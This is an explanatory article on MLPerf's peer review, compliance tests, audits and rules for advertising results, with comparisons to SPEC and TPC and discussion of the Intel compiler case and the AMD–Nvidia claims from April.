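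When company A objects to company B's submission, it tags the issue "by A" and "against B". If company C agrees with the complaint, it adds its own "by" tag. Objections are never anonymous. A is supposed to discuss the problem with B after filing, which makes sense because a discussion held first could run past the deadline. If B shows, for example, that a configuration file sets ε to 10⁻⁵ later in the run, A removes its tag. The chair closes any issue that has no "by" tag left when the filing period ends.

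If B admits the mistake, B adds the tag "fix_required" and starts work. Otherwise B replies by the following Monday. The committee settles the easy cases on Tuesday, asks for more information on the rest and decides those on Thursday. If the committee upholds the objection, it adds "fix_required" itself and gives B guidance on what fix would be acceptable. If not, it closes the issue.

ε affects every training step, so B has to change the line and train again to correct the error. One run takes about 6.5 hours on a single machine, so ten would take about 65 hours. The committee finalises the scores on the Tuesday after its Thursday decision, which leaves B enough time to repeat one ten-run test on that machine but not three.

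B then submits the corrected code as a pull request, and the objectors remove their tags if they are satisfied. If A still objects, the committee decides at its final meeting. It can accept the fix and close the issue, or reject the fix and ask B to withdraw the result or move it to the open division. A result moved there stays public but is no longer comparable with closed-division results.

### Consensus, votes and ties

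The committee discusses each issue and tries to reach what MLPerf calls "grudging consensus", an outcome that members accept even if some dislike it. If that fails, the submitters vote. Each organisation has one vote and casts it openly, aloud or in a shared spreadsheet. With two options, a simple majority decides, which is 13 votes if all 24 submitters take part.

Votes with more than two options use the Condorcet method, in which members rank the options and the chair compares them two at a time. Suppose the committee must choose what to do with B's result, and the 24 members rank the options as follows:

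| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accept the fix | Move to open | Withdraw |
| 5 | Move to open | Accept the fix | Withdraw |
| 9 | Withdraw | Move to open | Accept the fix |

If the chair counted only first choices, accepting the fix would win with ten votes. In two-way comparisons, however, members prefer moving B's result to the open division over accepting the fix by 14 to 10, and over withdrawal by 15 to 9, so the result moves.

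Occasionally no option beats all the others. Suppose accepting the fix beats a move by 16 to 8, a move beats withdrawal by 17 to 7, and withdrawal beats accepting the fix by 15 to 9. MLPerf then applies the minimax rule, which picks the option whose largest defeat is the smallest. Here it picks accepting the fix, whose one defeat is by six votes.

If a vote is tied, someone who does not work for a submitter casts a single deciding vote. The review chair is first in line, followed by the working group's neutral chairs, who share one vote, and then the power group's neutral chairs if the working group's neutral chairs have invited them. Eligible voters may be scarce. Miro Hodak, one of the two co-chairs of the inference working group, works for AMD, which submits in most rounds. A neutral chair may also decline to vote. If nobody is able and willing to vote, a random number generator breaks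 the tie.

A tie after a full discussion suggests that both readings of the rule are defensible, and a deadlock would delay publication for everyone else.

Submitters also have a stronger power, which they can use without an objection. By a two-thirds vote, rounded up, they can depart from the rules or exclude a submission that conflicts with MLPerf's purpose of producing fair and useful results. In a round with 24 submitters this takes 16 votes, so nine submitters can block it. MLPerf's examples are a schedule that proves unworkable and a submission that members judge deceptive or of no interest to the community.

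The higher threshold makes sense because nobody has to show that the submission broke a particular rule. It protects submitters less than it seems to, because 13 members can uphold an objection and then reject the fix, and the committee will ask the company to leave the closed division. The objectors must cite a rule, but the same 13 votes decide what the rule means.

### Errors worth less than 2%

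Some errors are too small to justify a rerun. The committee may waive a correction if everyone agrees that the entry contains a mistake but the mistake changes performance by less than 2% and does not change the order of the competitors. The submitter must still correct the mistake in future rounds.

The 2% limit applies to all the errors in a submission together. For example, a submission might report a training time of 20.0 minutes with two errors that improved it by 0.8% and 0.9%. Without them, the time would be about 20.34 minutes. If the nearest rival took 21 minutes, the committee could waive both errors and the published time would stay at 20.0. If the rival took 20.3 minutes, the errors would have changed the order and the submitter would have to fix them. A third error worth 0.5% would also rule out a waiver, because the total would be 2.2%.

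The limit is reasonable because it is smaller than the noise that remains in published training times. Rerunning a large language-model test to remove a 1% error would also use thousands of GPU-hours and give buyers almost no useful information.

Showing that an error changes a result by less than 2% can be difficult because times vary between runs. In the supercomputer suite, Farrell and colleagues found that times on CosmoFlow, which estimates properties of the universe from maps of dark matter, had a standard deviation of 11.1% between runs in most submissions. They traced the variation to the number of epochs each run needed, not to the speed of the machines. If an error affects only speed, the submitter can therefore measure throughput with and without it in a short test.

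An error that changes how the model learns, such as the wrong ε, is harder to measure because its effect appears only in complete runs. With a standard deviation of 11.1%, it would take nearly 250 runs of each version to measure a 2% difference with a standard error of one percentage point. No submitter will run that many during a review, so the committee has to rely on judgement or insist on a fix.

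### Voting on one's own entry

Members may vote on objections to their own submissions. MLPerf describes this as a balance of interests and a practical response to having competitors on the committee. If every company with a stake in a result had to abstain, hardly anyone who understood the test would be left to vote.

When one company objects to another's entry, their two votes cancel, but several objecting rivals have more votes than the submitter. Suppose three companies object to company B's result and the other 20 members favour B by 11 to 9. B would win if the interested parties could not vote, but with their votes the count is 12 to 12 and the tie-break decides. A company with the best result on a popular test is especially vulnerable, since every company below it moves up a place if the result is removed.

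Business ties can discourage submitters from voting against each other. The rule that affiliates share a vote covers parents and subsidiaries but not customers or suppliers. *Posts by Neha Mathews*, on AMD's blog, says that AMD "and its partners" provided results in the September round. Those partners have their own votes, as do the companies that build systems around Nvidia's chips. Because voting is open, a chip supplier can see when a server maker votes against it.

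Two companies that must review each other could also agree to overlook each other's faults. Other submitters limit this risk, because any of them can read both packages and file an objection, and a company that ranks lower because of the deal has a good reason to check. This protection is weaker when few companies enter a test or when most entries run the same vendor's code.

One argument for using competitors as reviewers is that they have relevant knowledge as well as a motive to look for violations. Under the inference rules, for example, a submitter may replace a dense calculation with a mathematically equivalent sparse one, which skips multiplications by zero. The submitter must not prune the model, which means setting small weights to zero so that there is more to skip. A pruned model might still pass the accuracy test, but a reviewer who has written similar code for a rival chip is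 more likely than a generalist to check where the zeros came from.

Habana Labs, a chip maker that submitted results, made a similar case. In a statement printed by AIwire (2021), it called MLPerf the only reliable benchmark for the AI industry because of its explicit rules, and said the month-long peer review further validated the results. Habana had just published results, so it had good reason to praise the process that approved them. Still, a smaller chip maker probably needs this approval more than Nvidia does, because buyers have less experience with its products.

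MLPerf's rules require an investigator with no conflict of interest for complaints made after publication. But that procedure handles one complaint at a time. Before publication, someone has to read every entry in a round within about two weeks, and competitors will do that at their own expense.

### What review has caught

The best figures come from the first inference round, v0.5, in 2019. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed-division results. MLPerf released 166 of those results, so about one in thirteen never appeared. If each issue affected a different result, more than one result in five had a problem. The true share could be higher or lower, because some issues may have covered several results and some results may have had several issues.

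Some submissions missed the accuracy target or the latency limit, and others ran too few queries. Some submitters had misread the rules. Most of these errors would have made the published speeds misleading. For example, a system that misses its latency limit has not shown that it can serve users at the stated rate.

The figures cover issues found by the whole process, not just by competitors. Scripts and LoadGen's own checks identified many of them, and only about three engineers had to go through the submissions by hand. Reddi and colleagues don't say how many of the 40 issues were found by scripts rather than people, or how many were honest mistakes rather than attempts to gain an advantage. The figures are good evidence that results need checking before publication, but weak evidence that competitors are the best people to do it.

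In the same round, many inference systems contained proprietary parts, such as the software that converts weights to fewer bits, and submitters were allowed to keep these private. Reddi and colleagues say this made peer review difficult, and MLPerf developed a set of test runs to help.

Reviewers also had little to compare against in the open division, which accounted for the other 429 of the 595 results that MLPerf cleared. The open division allows most departures that would justify an objection in the closed division, provided the submitter documents them.

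There is much less public evidence from later rounds. Mathews writes that peer review validated all of AMD's results in September but mentions no corrections. Even a count of rejected entries would be incomplete, because a failed check can expose a faulty reference record, as the failed check in psyhtest's bug report probably did.

### Closed meetings and deleted records

Only committee members and that round's submitters may know the agenda, the arguments, the votes and the decisions. Members may describe the general nature of a decision to outsiders, because the decision may show that a rule needs changing. A company may also tell its suppliers and partners what it had to fix.

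The committee tracks its decisions as issues in the private submission repository. MLCommons deletes that repository, including the list of objections, when the next round's results come out or the benchmark ends. Reddi and colleagues write that the 2019 packages went to a public GitHub repository for review. If that is exact, MLPerf closed the process to the public later.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to admit a mistake. B can accept that its ε was wrong, rerun the test and publish a correct time without a competitor using the error in its advertising. Confidentiality also makes objections less useful as publicity, which fits MLPerf's instruction that the review is not for litigating details "in an effort to disqualify competitors". Companies that submit preview entries have another reason to want privacy, because those entries describe unreleased hardware.

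Buyers can't tell whether a result passed without comment or survived a 12–12 vote, and they never learn which companies tend to need corrections. MLCommons could publish a tally of each round's objections, fixes, waivers and withdrawals, without company names. This would reveal little more than the general nature of the decisions, and would let outsiders see whether reviewers still find as many problems as they did in 2019.

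Decisions also set no precedent, so members can settle an awkward case on its facts without worrying that later companies will cite it. The committee is supposed to put any lesson into the rules through the normal process, so that the next round's submitters can read it. This works when somebody does write the rule, as happened with the limit on late packages.

In the MLCommons GitHub discussion that followed the late packages of 2022, Arjun Suresh doubted that the ban on precedents would matter in practice. He asked whether it would be unfair for the committee to hold a vote for one late submitter and refuse the next. In the same discussion, Nvidia's Dilip Sequeira placed the dispute that led to the limit in the v2.0 round, but Suresh replied that it had happened in v1.1.

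These gaps in the record hurt newcomers most. A company that joins this year has no right to see last year's decisions, while its rivals' engineers may remember how the committee voted and why. Suresh also noted that more submitters attend the review meetings than the working-group meetings where members write the rules, so some people vote on rules they had no part in discussing. Sequeira answered that everyone must read the rulebook, but that MLPerf is "customarily very generous to new submitters". This leniency helps a university through its first round, but it also means that an experienced company may face a heavier penalty for the same mistake, and nobody outside can check how much heavier.

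The older rules draw both the voters and the review pairs from the submitters in a round. Endpoints accepts results all year, so a result may arrive when no rival is submitting. MLCommons (2026) promised in March that peer review would stay "fully intact", but did not set out a new way to choose reviewers. The first demonstration had results from five organisations: AMD, Google, Intel, KRAI and Nvidia. If those five formed a committee under the older rules, three votes would decide an objection and four could exclude a competitor.

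## Compliance tests and audits

Competitors can read each other's submissions, but the software that runs the model may be a compiled library that they can't inspect. If such a library stored its answer to every image and reused it when the same image came up again, the code that calls the library would look the same as in a legitimate entry, and the logs would show fast, correct answers.

Compliance tests are extra runs that can expose cheating. The organisers change something that should make no difference to a system that follows the rules, such as how often images repeat, and compare the result with the official run. MLPerf requires these tests in the closed division and in the network division, where queries reach a data-centre system over a network.

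### How a compliance run works

The tests are built into LoadGen, the program that sends the queries. The submitter copies a small settings file, audit.config, into the folder where the benchmark starts and then runs the benchmark as usual. LoadGen checks for the file at the start of every run. If the file is there, LoadGen uses its settings instead of the normal ones and records this in its log. A script then checks the speed, the accuracy or both, and copies the logs into the submission package. MLPerf tells submitters to delete the file afterwards, because leaving it there would turn their next official run into a compliance run.

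The tests can reveal an anomaly but not its cause. If one does, the submitter has to explain it to the review committee.

| Test | Cheat or error | Extra run | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST01 | Wrong answers during the speed run | LoadGen records a random selection of answers | They agree with the answers from the accuracy run |
| TEST04 | Storing and reusing answers | One part without repeated samples, one with them | Repeated samples are not significantly faster |
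| TEST05 | Tuning to the announced random seed | Speed run with different seeds | Speed stays about the same |
| TEST06 | Padded or miscounted text | Speed run with recorded answers | The reported tokens match the text |
| TEST07 | Lower accuracy during the speed run | Science questions in speed mode | Accuracy holds up |
| TEST09 | Answers of unusual length | Measures the average answer length | Within 10% of the reference |

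LoadGen normally discards the answers in a speed run because recording them could slow the system down, so without TEST01 a system could return nonsense at high speed. The recorded answers may legitimately differ slightly from those in the accuracy run, since a system may group queries into different batches and round differently. If the direct comparison fails, the submitter has to add two accuracy files to the package, one for the baseline and one for the compliance run, so that reviewers can see whether the differing answers are equally good.

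A system could gain a lot by storing and reusing its answers. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf™ Inference v2.1 with NVIDIA GPU-Based Benchmarks on Dell PowerEdge Servers* lists a library of only 1,024 images for the ResNet-50 speed run. The first inference rules required 270,336 queries in the server scenario, which would use each image in a library that size 264 times on average. A system that stored its answers could answer 99.6% of the queries without running the model.

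As of September 2025, only three models needed TEST04: ResNet-50, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, and PointPainting, which detects objects for self-driving cars. Many other models were probably exempt because their work per sample varies too much. If LoadGen repeated one short sentence to a translation system, the system would run faster even if it stored no results.

In May 2024, MLPerf required TEST05 for six models, including ResNet-50 and BERT. By September 2025, it no longer required the test for any model. Submitters learn the seed a week before the deadline, and someone who used it to work out the exact order and timing of the queries could plan the batches in advance. Dropping TEST05 means one less run in every scenario, but the short notice is now the main protection against this kind of tuning.

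### Checking language models

Under the September 2025 list, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x7B needed only TEST06. GPT-J, an older and smaller language model, needed no compliance test.

Language-model speed is usually measured in tokens per second. A model marks the end of its answer with a special token, so a system could seem faster by continuing to produce these tokens after the answer was complete. TEST06 therefore allows at most one end token per answer and checks that the reported number of tokens equals the length of the text. It also checks that the first token the system reported is the first token of the finished answer, because a system could otherwise meet the limit on time to first token by immediately sending a meaningless token.

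GPT-OSS 120B, which joined the suite in v6.0 this April, needed new tests because MLCommons used different data for speed and accuracy for the first time in MLPerf Inference. In the speed run, the model summarises medical articles with little reasoning. In the accuracy run, it works on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming with a lot of reasoning. A submitter could easily tell the two kinds of query apart and round the weights more heavily for the summaries.

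TEST07 runs GPQA, the set of science questions, in speed mode. MLCommons left out the mathematics and programming questions because using all three sets would take too much computing. Heavy rounding might damage the model's programming more than its science, and TEST07 would not show that.

TEST09 checks the length of the summaries, because a system could raise its measured speed by writing longer ones. Articles average 5,000 tokens and summaries 1,250, but only the summary tokens count towards the speed. Suppose reading an article takes as long as writing 250 tokens. An average summary then takes as long as writing 1,500 tokens, of which 1,250 count. If the system wrote summaries twice as long, 2,500 out of 2,750 tokens would count, and its measured speed would rise by 9% although the chip was no faster. TEST09 limits the extra length to 10%, which reduces the possible gain to about 1.5%.

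GPT-OSS 120B was also in September's v6.1 round, so TEST07 and TEST09 presumably applied there too. HardverFokusz.hu reported that Nvidia's GB300 led that round among both 8-GPU and 72-GPU systems.

All of these tests share a weakness, which is that the submitter runs them on its own machine, where its software can look for audit.config just as LoadGen does. A dishonest submitter could write software that stops storing answers whenever the file is present. LoadGen can detect changes to its own source code, but it cannot inspect the software it is testing. The first inference rules banned software from detecting a benchmark and behaving differently, but a submitter who broke that rule could probably also pass the compliance tests. Catching such a submitter requires someone else to choose what to run.

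### What an auditor does

MLPerf intended the compliance tests to complement audits by outsiders. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes how an audit should proceed and refers to the inference rules for the choice of system. Those rules allow at most two audits per round. One submission is drawn at random, and the review committee may pick another. An audited system must be in the available category, meaning that customers can already buy or rent it.

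If that limit still holds, at least 28 of the 30 organisations in September's round had no audit. If each submitter has an equal chance in the random draw and rounds stay this size, a company that enters two rounds a year for five years has about a 29% chance of at least one random audit. The committee's own choice matters more for a company whose results look suspicious, because its rivals can push for an audit.

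The auditor and the company first sign a confidentiality agreement, since the auditor may see code that the company keeps from its competitors. The auditor then gets remote access to the machine. If direct access is impossible, the company shares its screen and types the commands the auditor dictates. A session takes at least four hours and can take several days on a slow system, though the two sides may split it up.

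The auditor first confirms that the machine being audited is the one that produced the result, comparing its processors, memory, storage, accelerators and network cards with the system description in the submission. The company downloads a fresh copy of the code it submitted, and the auditor checks the versions of the operating system, drivers and inference software. The auditor must record any significant change to the code, such as a different way of rounding the weights. The company must explain any mismatch in writing to the auditor and MLCommons.

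The company must also show that the system and its software met the rules for the available category at the time of submission.

Next, the auditor chooses which of the submitted tests and scenarios to rerun. The auditor can pick any or all of them, or draw some at random, so the company can't prepare only its best one. By convention, MLPerf treats a difference of more than 2% as material. If a company published 100,000 tokens per second, for example, the rerun should reach at least 98,000. LoadGen must also mark the run as valid, and the model must meet its accuracy target.

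For results that include power, the auditor compares the energy figures in the same way. The power log must also cover the same period as the run, because a company could otherwise report power from a time when the machine was less busy.

The auditor may also ask for compliance tests, and then questions the engineers about the whole process, including how the system prepares the data, what number formats it uses, and how the engineers set the chip's clock and run the fans.

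A rerun can expose a machine that was faster than its description implied, or made-up logs, which the submission checker accepts if the numbers are consistent. It is less useful against small advantages, because a company that picked a lucky run 1.5% above its usual speed would stay within the tolerance. A remote auditor also depends on what the machine reports about itself.

The guidelines include no penalty for a failed rerun. MLPerf's separate rules for published results cover faults whose correction would cut performance by more than 5%. A machine that ran 3% slower for the auditor would exceed the audit's 2% tolerance but not the 5% threshold.

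### Breaking the model on purpose

The auditor can test for stored answers by asking the company to damage the model slightly. Jiang suggests removing a ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or adding an arbitrary shortcut between two layers.

A network's weights work only with the layers it was trained with. Removing one layer, such as a ReLU, gives every later layer inputs it was not trained on, so the answers become bad. But a ReLU takes very little computing, so the machine should still run at about the same speed without it. An honest company can therefore show that its accuracy collapses while its speed barely changes.

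| After the change | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Speed stays about the same | The system is running the altered model, as it should | The answers probably come from storage |
| Speed drops sharply | The software may have had a special shortcut for the original model | The system may have ignored the change and fallen back on other code |

The result in the lower left may have a legitimate explanation. Many libraries combine a convolution and the ReLU after it into one fast operation, and removing the ReLU could prevent this. The auditor would have to check whether the software also combines these operations in other models.

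This test is harder to evade than TEST04 because the auditor decides during the session which layer to change, whereas a program can recognise TEST04's settings file by its name.

Jiang also asks the company to show that its software can speed up models outside MLPerf, or the same model with different dimensions, such as BERT with a different vocabulary size or number of attention heads. The company may instead cite blog posts by developers who have used the software on other models. These are much weaker evidence than a run, because they can show that the software works on other models without showing that the submitted speed came from the same features.

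### When tuning for the benchmark goes too far

Serious submitters all tune their software for MLPerf, and much of that work helps customers. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software improvements raised performance by up to 1.6 times between v6.0 and v6.1. Customers effectively get a faster machine at no extra cost if the gain carries over to other models, but the published speed would mislead buyers if the software improved only on the benchmark's own models.

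MLPerf's first inference rules banned several kinds of narrow tuning. Software could not contain information about the test data or assume that a run would end after a certain number of queries. For quantisation, the conversion of weights to fewer bits, the description of the method had to be much smaller than the weights it produced. Otherwise, a submitter could have effectively replaced the model by writing a "rounding method" that listed a new value for every weight.

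SPEC, the consortium that inspired MLPerf, has had to define the limit more precisely. Its SPEC CPU 2026 suites measure processors with 52 programs, supplied as source code. Testers choose the compiler, which translates the source code into instructions for the processor. They may use a better compiler, but not what SPEC calls a "benchmark special", a performance method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it wouldn't reasonably help independently written, real-world code.

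The 2026 run rules set out four tests for deciding whether something is a benchmark special. Tests A and B are meant to be objective.

- Test A counts against the method. It applies if the method is triggered by something specific to SPEC, such as a file name, if the compiler contains parts of a benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation.
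- Test B counts in its favour. The method must speed up at least one independent, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with it and the median of ten without it.

Suppose a real program takes a median of 200 seconds without the method. If it takes 196 seconds with the method, the gain is 2.0% and the method passes test B. At 197 seconds, the gain is 1.5% and the method fails the test, but this alone doesn't make it a benchmark special.

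If a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC turns to tests C and D, which require judgement. Test C counts against a method that applies only under conditions so specific that a real program would hardly ever meet them. Test D counts in favour of a method that helps very different programs, or that the developers of a community compiler have accepted. Loop unrolling, which reduces the overhead of repeated steps, is one of SPEC's examples of a broadly useful technique.

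SPEC allows testers to try many combinations of compiler settings and keep the fastest. It separates "base" results, which require common compiler settings for every program in a suite, from optional "peak" results, which allow separate tuning of each program. A buyer who doesn't plan to tune individual programs can look at the base result.

Test B's weakness is that it doesn't require gains to be proportionate. A method that doubled the speed of a SPEC program and made one real program 2% faster would pass, and SPEC would not treat it as a benchmark special unless somebody could show that test A applied. The published score would still greatly overstate what most customers gained. A stricter rule would be hard to write because ordinary optimisations also help some programs far more than others.

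### The Intel compiler case

In early 2024, SPEC ruled against an optimisation in an Intel compiler that affected a test in the SPEC CPU 2017 suites. The test is based on Xalan, a program that transforms XML documents. According to Neowin, SPEC found that the compiler used "a priori knowledge" of the SPEC code and data to make a change with narrow applicability.

SPEC said it would no longer publish results made with the affected compiler, and added a note to the existing ones. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* puts the number of flagged results at more than 2,600. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* had earlier reported over 2,000, then over 2,500. Most came from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors (Sapphire Rapids). Neowin describes the results as removed, but the other two reports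 describe a note attached to them, so "flagged" is more accurate. The Tom's Hardware report includes no reply from Intel.

According to the tech site Phoronix, as cited by Tom's Hardware, the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. SPEC calculates that score as a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten integer programs' scores. If only one program improved, it must have become 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, times as fast. Optimising one program could therefore change the ranking of two processors that performed equally on the other nine.

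SPEC peer-reviews results before publishing them on its website, so reviewers had already let thousands of these results through. Each one probably looked fine, because the tester had named a real compiler that customers could get. The problem was inside the compiler, and reviewing more results individually would have been a poor way to find it. A better way is to run the compiler on a program that resembles the benchmark but isn't part of it, and check whether the gain remains. Jiang's request to run BERT with different dimensions follows the same principle.

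One vendor's decision can also affect many other companies. Server makers often use the processor maker's compiler, so companies that had no part in the optimisation may have had notes added to their own results.

### Who should do the checking

MLPerf, SPEC and the database consortium TPC each rely mainly on a different kind of checker.

SPEC's rules for its CPU suites assume that the tester is honest, and no independent auditor checks the results. Review is optional, because testers may publish results elsewhere if they follow the rules. The main safeguard is that others should be able to buy the same components, run the same programs and get nearly the same speed. If SPEC suspects a violation, it can require the tester to repeat the test or fix the problem.

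Members of SPEC's committees review the results. In SPEC's Open Systems Group, companies pay full dues, universities and other non-profit bodies pay less, and both can gain the right to vote in committees (SPEC, 2024). A university can therefore help to judge results without submitting any, whereas MLPerf normally gives votes only to the submitters in a round. Each member of the group's steering committee must contribute the equivalent of at least one full-time engineer.

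Unlike SPEC, TPC does not assume that companies are honest. For its main database benchmarks, a company must hire an independent auditor certified by TPC, who has to approve every result before publication. MLPerf audits only a few results. TPC's audits make each result slower and more expensive to produce, which probably discourages small companies and frequent updates. Because the company pays the auditor, the system relies on auditors caring more about their certification than about pleasing a client.

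| Check | Main cost | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf review by submitters | Competitors' engineering time | Code that departs from the reference | Behaviour hidden in closed libraries |
| MLPerf compliance tests | Extra runs of at least ten minutes each | Stored or wrong answers | Software that recognises the test |
| MLPerf audit | Four hours to several days per system | False logs, misdescribed machines | Faults in entries that nobody selects |
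| SPEC committee review | Members' dues and staff time | Missing details, forbidden settings | Narrow tuning inside a compiler |
| TPC certified auditor | A professional audit for each result | False measurements, incorrect set-up | Tuning that the written rules allow |

TPC's approach suits databases better than it would suit MLPerf. The April inference round had 24 submitters, and its results became public less than a month after the deadline if it followed the usual calendar. Auditing one system from each submitter at Jiang's minimum of four hours would take 96 hours, not counting preparation or reports, and many submitters enter several systems. MLPerf instead has competitors review every submission and reserves the time-consuming audits for one or two entries. This is a reasonable use of limited auditing time as long as the random draw continues, because a committee of competitors might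 otherwise audit only the companies it already distrusts.

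## Publishing and advertising reviewed results

MLCommons publishes a round's results and submitted code all at once by updating its results page. Under the 2024 rules, MLPerf lists closed and open results in separate tables, with a third table for the network division in data-centre inference.

Publishing all results together stops a company from announcing a record a few days before a rival's faster result appears. MLCommons drafts a neutral press release during the review, and submitters must include it when they brief journalists under embargo. In the two days before publication, submitters can check a draft of the results page and send corrections. Each company then writes its own announcement, and MLCommons has much less control over these.

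### What has to appear beside a score

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require an announcement to name the submitting organisation, the benchmark and its version, and the system. A footnote must add the division, the scenario, the date and source of retrieval, and the result's identifier, such as 5.1-0072 for an entry in round v5.1, so that readers can find the entry in the public tables. The footnote must be legible, and if an image comes with text, the footnote must be part of the text.

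Anyone may run an MLPerf test, but only MLCommons members and approved test partners can submit results for review. Others may publish their scores if they put "unverified" next to each one and add the footnote "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." If they compare an unverified score with a verified one, they must also warn that the unverified score may come from different methods or code.

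Large submitters also use the "unverified" label. NVIDIA (2025) compared its new Blackwell Ultra chips with its older Hopper chips on DeepSeek-R1, using a reviewed entry for Blackwell Ultra and an unverified result for Hopper. The label matters here because a vendor has little reason to tune the old chip in a comparison meant to promote the new one. A company measuring a rival's machine would have even less reason to tune it, but the guidelines don't cover that case, since they describe unverified scores as results for "your product or service".

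Companies may compare MLPerf results only with other MLPerf results from compatible versions of the same test and scenario. They must state any difference in version, division, availability category, scenario, number of chips or verified status. If one result is open and the other closed, they must also explain why the open one would not qualify as closed.

For power, submitters may use only the system power measured under MLPerf's method. MLCommons gives an example of two companies whose systems have the same accelerator, but one company runs it at 250 watts and the other at 150.

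| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 1,000 | 900 |
| Accelerator's rated power | 250 W | 150 W |
| Measured system power | 500 W | 400 W |
| Frames per second per rated watt (banned) | 4 | 6 |
| Frames per second per measured watt (allowed) | 2 | 2.25 |

The rated figures would make the second system look 50% more efficient, but the measured figures show it is 12.5% more efficient, because the rest of each machine also uses power. Nvidia's November comparison of Endpoints results gave tokens per second per kilowatt of provisioned power, which seems to conflict with this rule, though Endpoints may have separate terms.

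Submitters may not publish any results for a benchmark version before its official publication date, and organisations that submitted nothing must wait another two weeks. This gives the reviewed results two weeks without competition from unreviewed ones. The wording is unclear on whether a company that submitted only an image classifier must wait the extra two weeks to publish an unreviewed language-model score, because it is a submitter in that round but not on that test.

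### Enforcing the rules through a trademark

MLCommons can't stop people from running its benchmarks and reporting the times, but it owns the MLPerf trademark. Companies may use the name only to report their scores accurately and in line with the guidelines.

Anyone, including outsiders, can report a violation by emailing MLCommons' executive director and the chairs of the relevant working group. If they agree there is a violation, they ask the company to correct it. If they can't settle the matter with the company, the working group may vote on it.

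A company must take down the offending material within three business days of hearing from MLCommons. MLCommons may also issue a public statement, bar the company from future rounds or, after repeated violations, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

Three business days is long enough for a misleading claim to influence a product launch. If results come out on a Wednesday and MLCommons notifies a company on Thursday, the claim can stay up until the following Tuesday, when most of the press coverage is probably over. The threat of exclusion from later rounds probably matters more to regular submitters, but it has little effect on a company that never submits. If a company leaves out the MLPerf name, MLCommons has no trademark to enforce.

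MLCommons is stricter with AILuminate, its benchmark for the safety of AI systems. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* ban publishing any unofficial result, even one labeled as unofficial. Companies can run practice tests, one of which uses the same private evaluator as the official test, but may discuss the results only internally. The ban prevents a company from advertising a good practice grade and never taking the official test. MLPerf's looser rule lets a university or a cloud customer publish a measurement without joining MLCommons.

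### Challenging a published result

A result can also turn out to be wrong after publication. Any MLCommons member can object to a published MLPerf result by emailing a working-group chair. The challenger must show that the submission broke the rules and that correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5% in total.

At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection. If they reject it, they send the objector their reasons. Otherwise, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. The investigator writes a report, typically about a page long, that includes the submitter's response. The chairs then answer the objector or investigate further. The report is confidential to the committee, and the rules set no deadline for any of these steps.

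The 5% threshold for challenging published results is higher than the 2% limit for waiving errors during review. If a company reports 100,000 tokens per second and the correct figure is 96,000, the 4% error is too large to waive during review but too small to challenge after publication. The higher threshold keeps MLPerf from reopening old rounds over small errors, but a 4% error is enough to change the order of two close rivals.

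Outsiders can report a misleading advertisement but can't formally challenge the result itself, so a buyer who finds a fault in the published code has to persuade a member to object.

### Nvidia's and AMD's claims in April

A vendor can follow all these rules and still mislead readers through its choice of tests and comparisons. In April, after the Inference v6.0 round, both Nvidia and AMD claimed success. AMD's announcement, which appears in Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*, compared single MI355X machines to Nvidia's B200 and newer B300 machines. The table shows AMD's speed as a percentage of Nvidia's.

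| Test and scenario | Against B200 | Against B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 115% | 82% |
| Wan 2.2 video, single stream | 93% | 87% |

AMD's chip was ahead of Nvidia's B200 in three of the six tests and level with it in one, but it was ahead of the B300 in only one. By choosing which Nvidia chip to compare, either company could truthfully advertise that its own chip matched or beat the other's in most tests. AMD published both comparisons, which is more than the guidelines require.

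The video result was in the open division because AMD ran only one of the two scenarios that the closed division requires. AMD said the run met the closed rules and could be compared directly with closed results. AMD may well be right, but open entries don't have to include compliance tests, so readers have less evidence for the claim.

AMD also gave a figure from after the deadline, which it said MLCommons had not verified. More tuning had improved AMD's software by about 16%, raising its video result from 93% to 108% of the B200's speed. The comparison still used Nvidia's figure from the deadline, so only AMD's result benefited from the extra time.

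The percentages also leave out the tests that AMD skipped. The Decoder noted that AMD had no results for DeepSeek-R1, where Nvidia had its strongest figures, or for the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL. Kim reported in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that an AMD representative said the company intended to submit DeepSeek results. AMD did so in September, according to its *Posts tagged MLPerf*. The gap in April therefore showed that AMD was not ready to publish, which is weaker evidence against its chips than a slow result would be. Some chips are missing entirely. Google submitted results in April, but Kim reported that it did not enter its current TPU.

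AMD's main headline was that it had passed a million tokens per second, using 11 machines on Llama 2 70B and 12 on GPT-OSS 120B. At the speeds it measured, one fewer machine would have produced about 960,000 tokens per second on Llama offline and about 965,000 on GPT-OSS. AMD used the fewest machines that would pass a million in both cases, so it probably chose the cluster sizes for that purpose.

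Digital Terminal puts the Llama cluster's efficiency in the server scenario at 93%, while Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) gives an average of 92% per server. The figures probably differ because the cluster has 87 GPUs, one fewer than eleven full machines would have. Its speed in the server scenario is 93% of a single machine's when compared per GPU and 92% when compared per machine.

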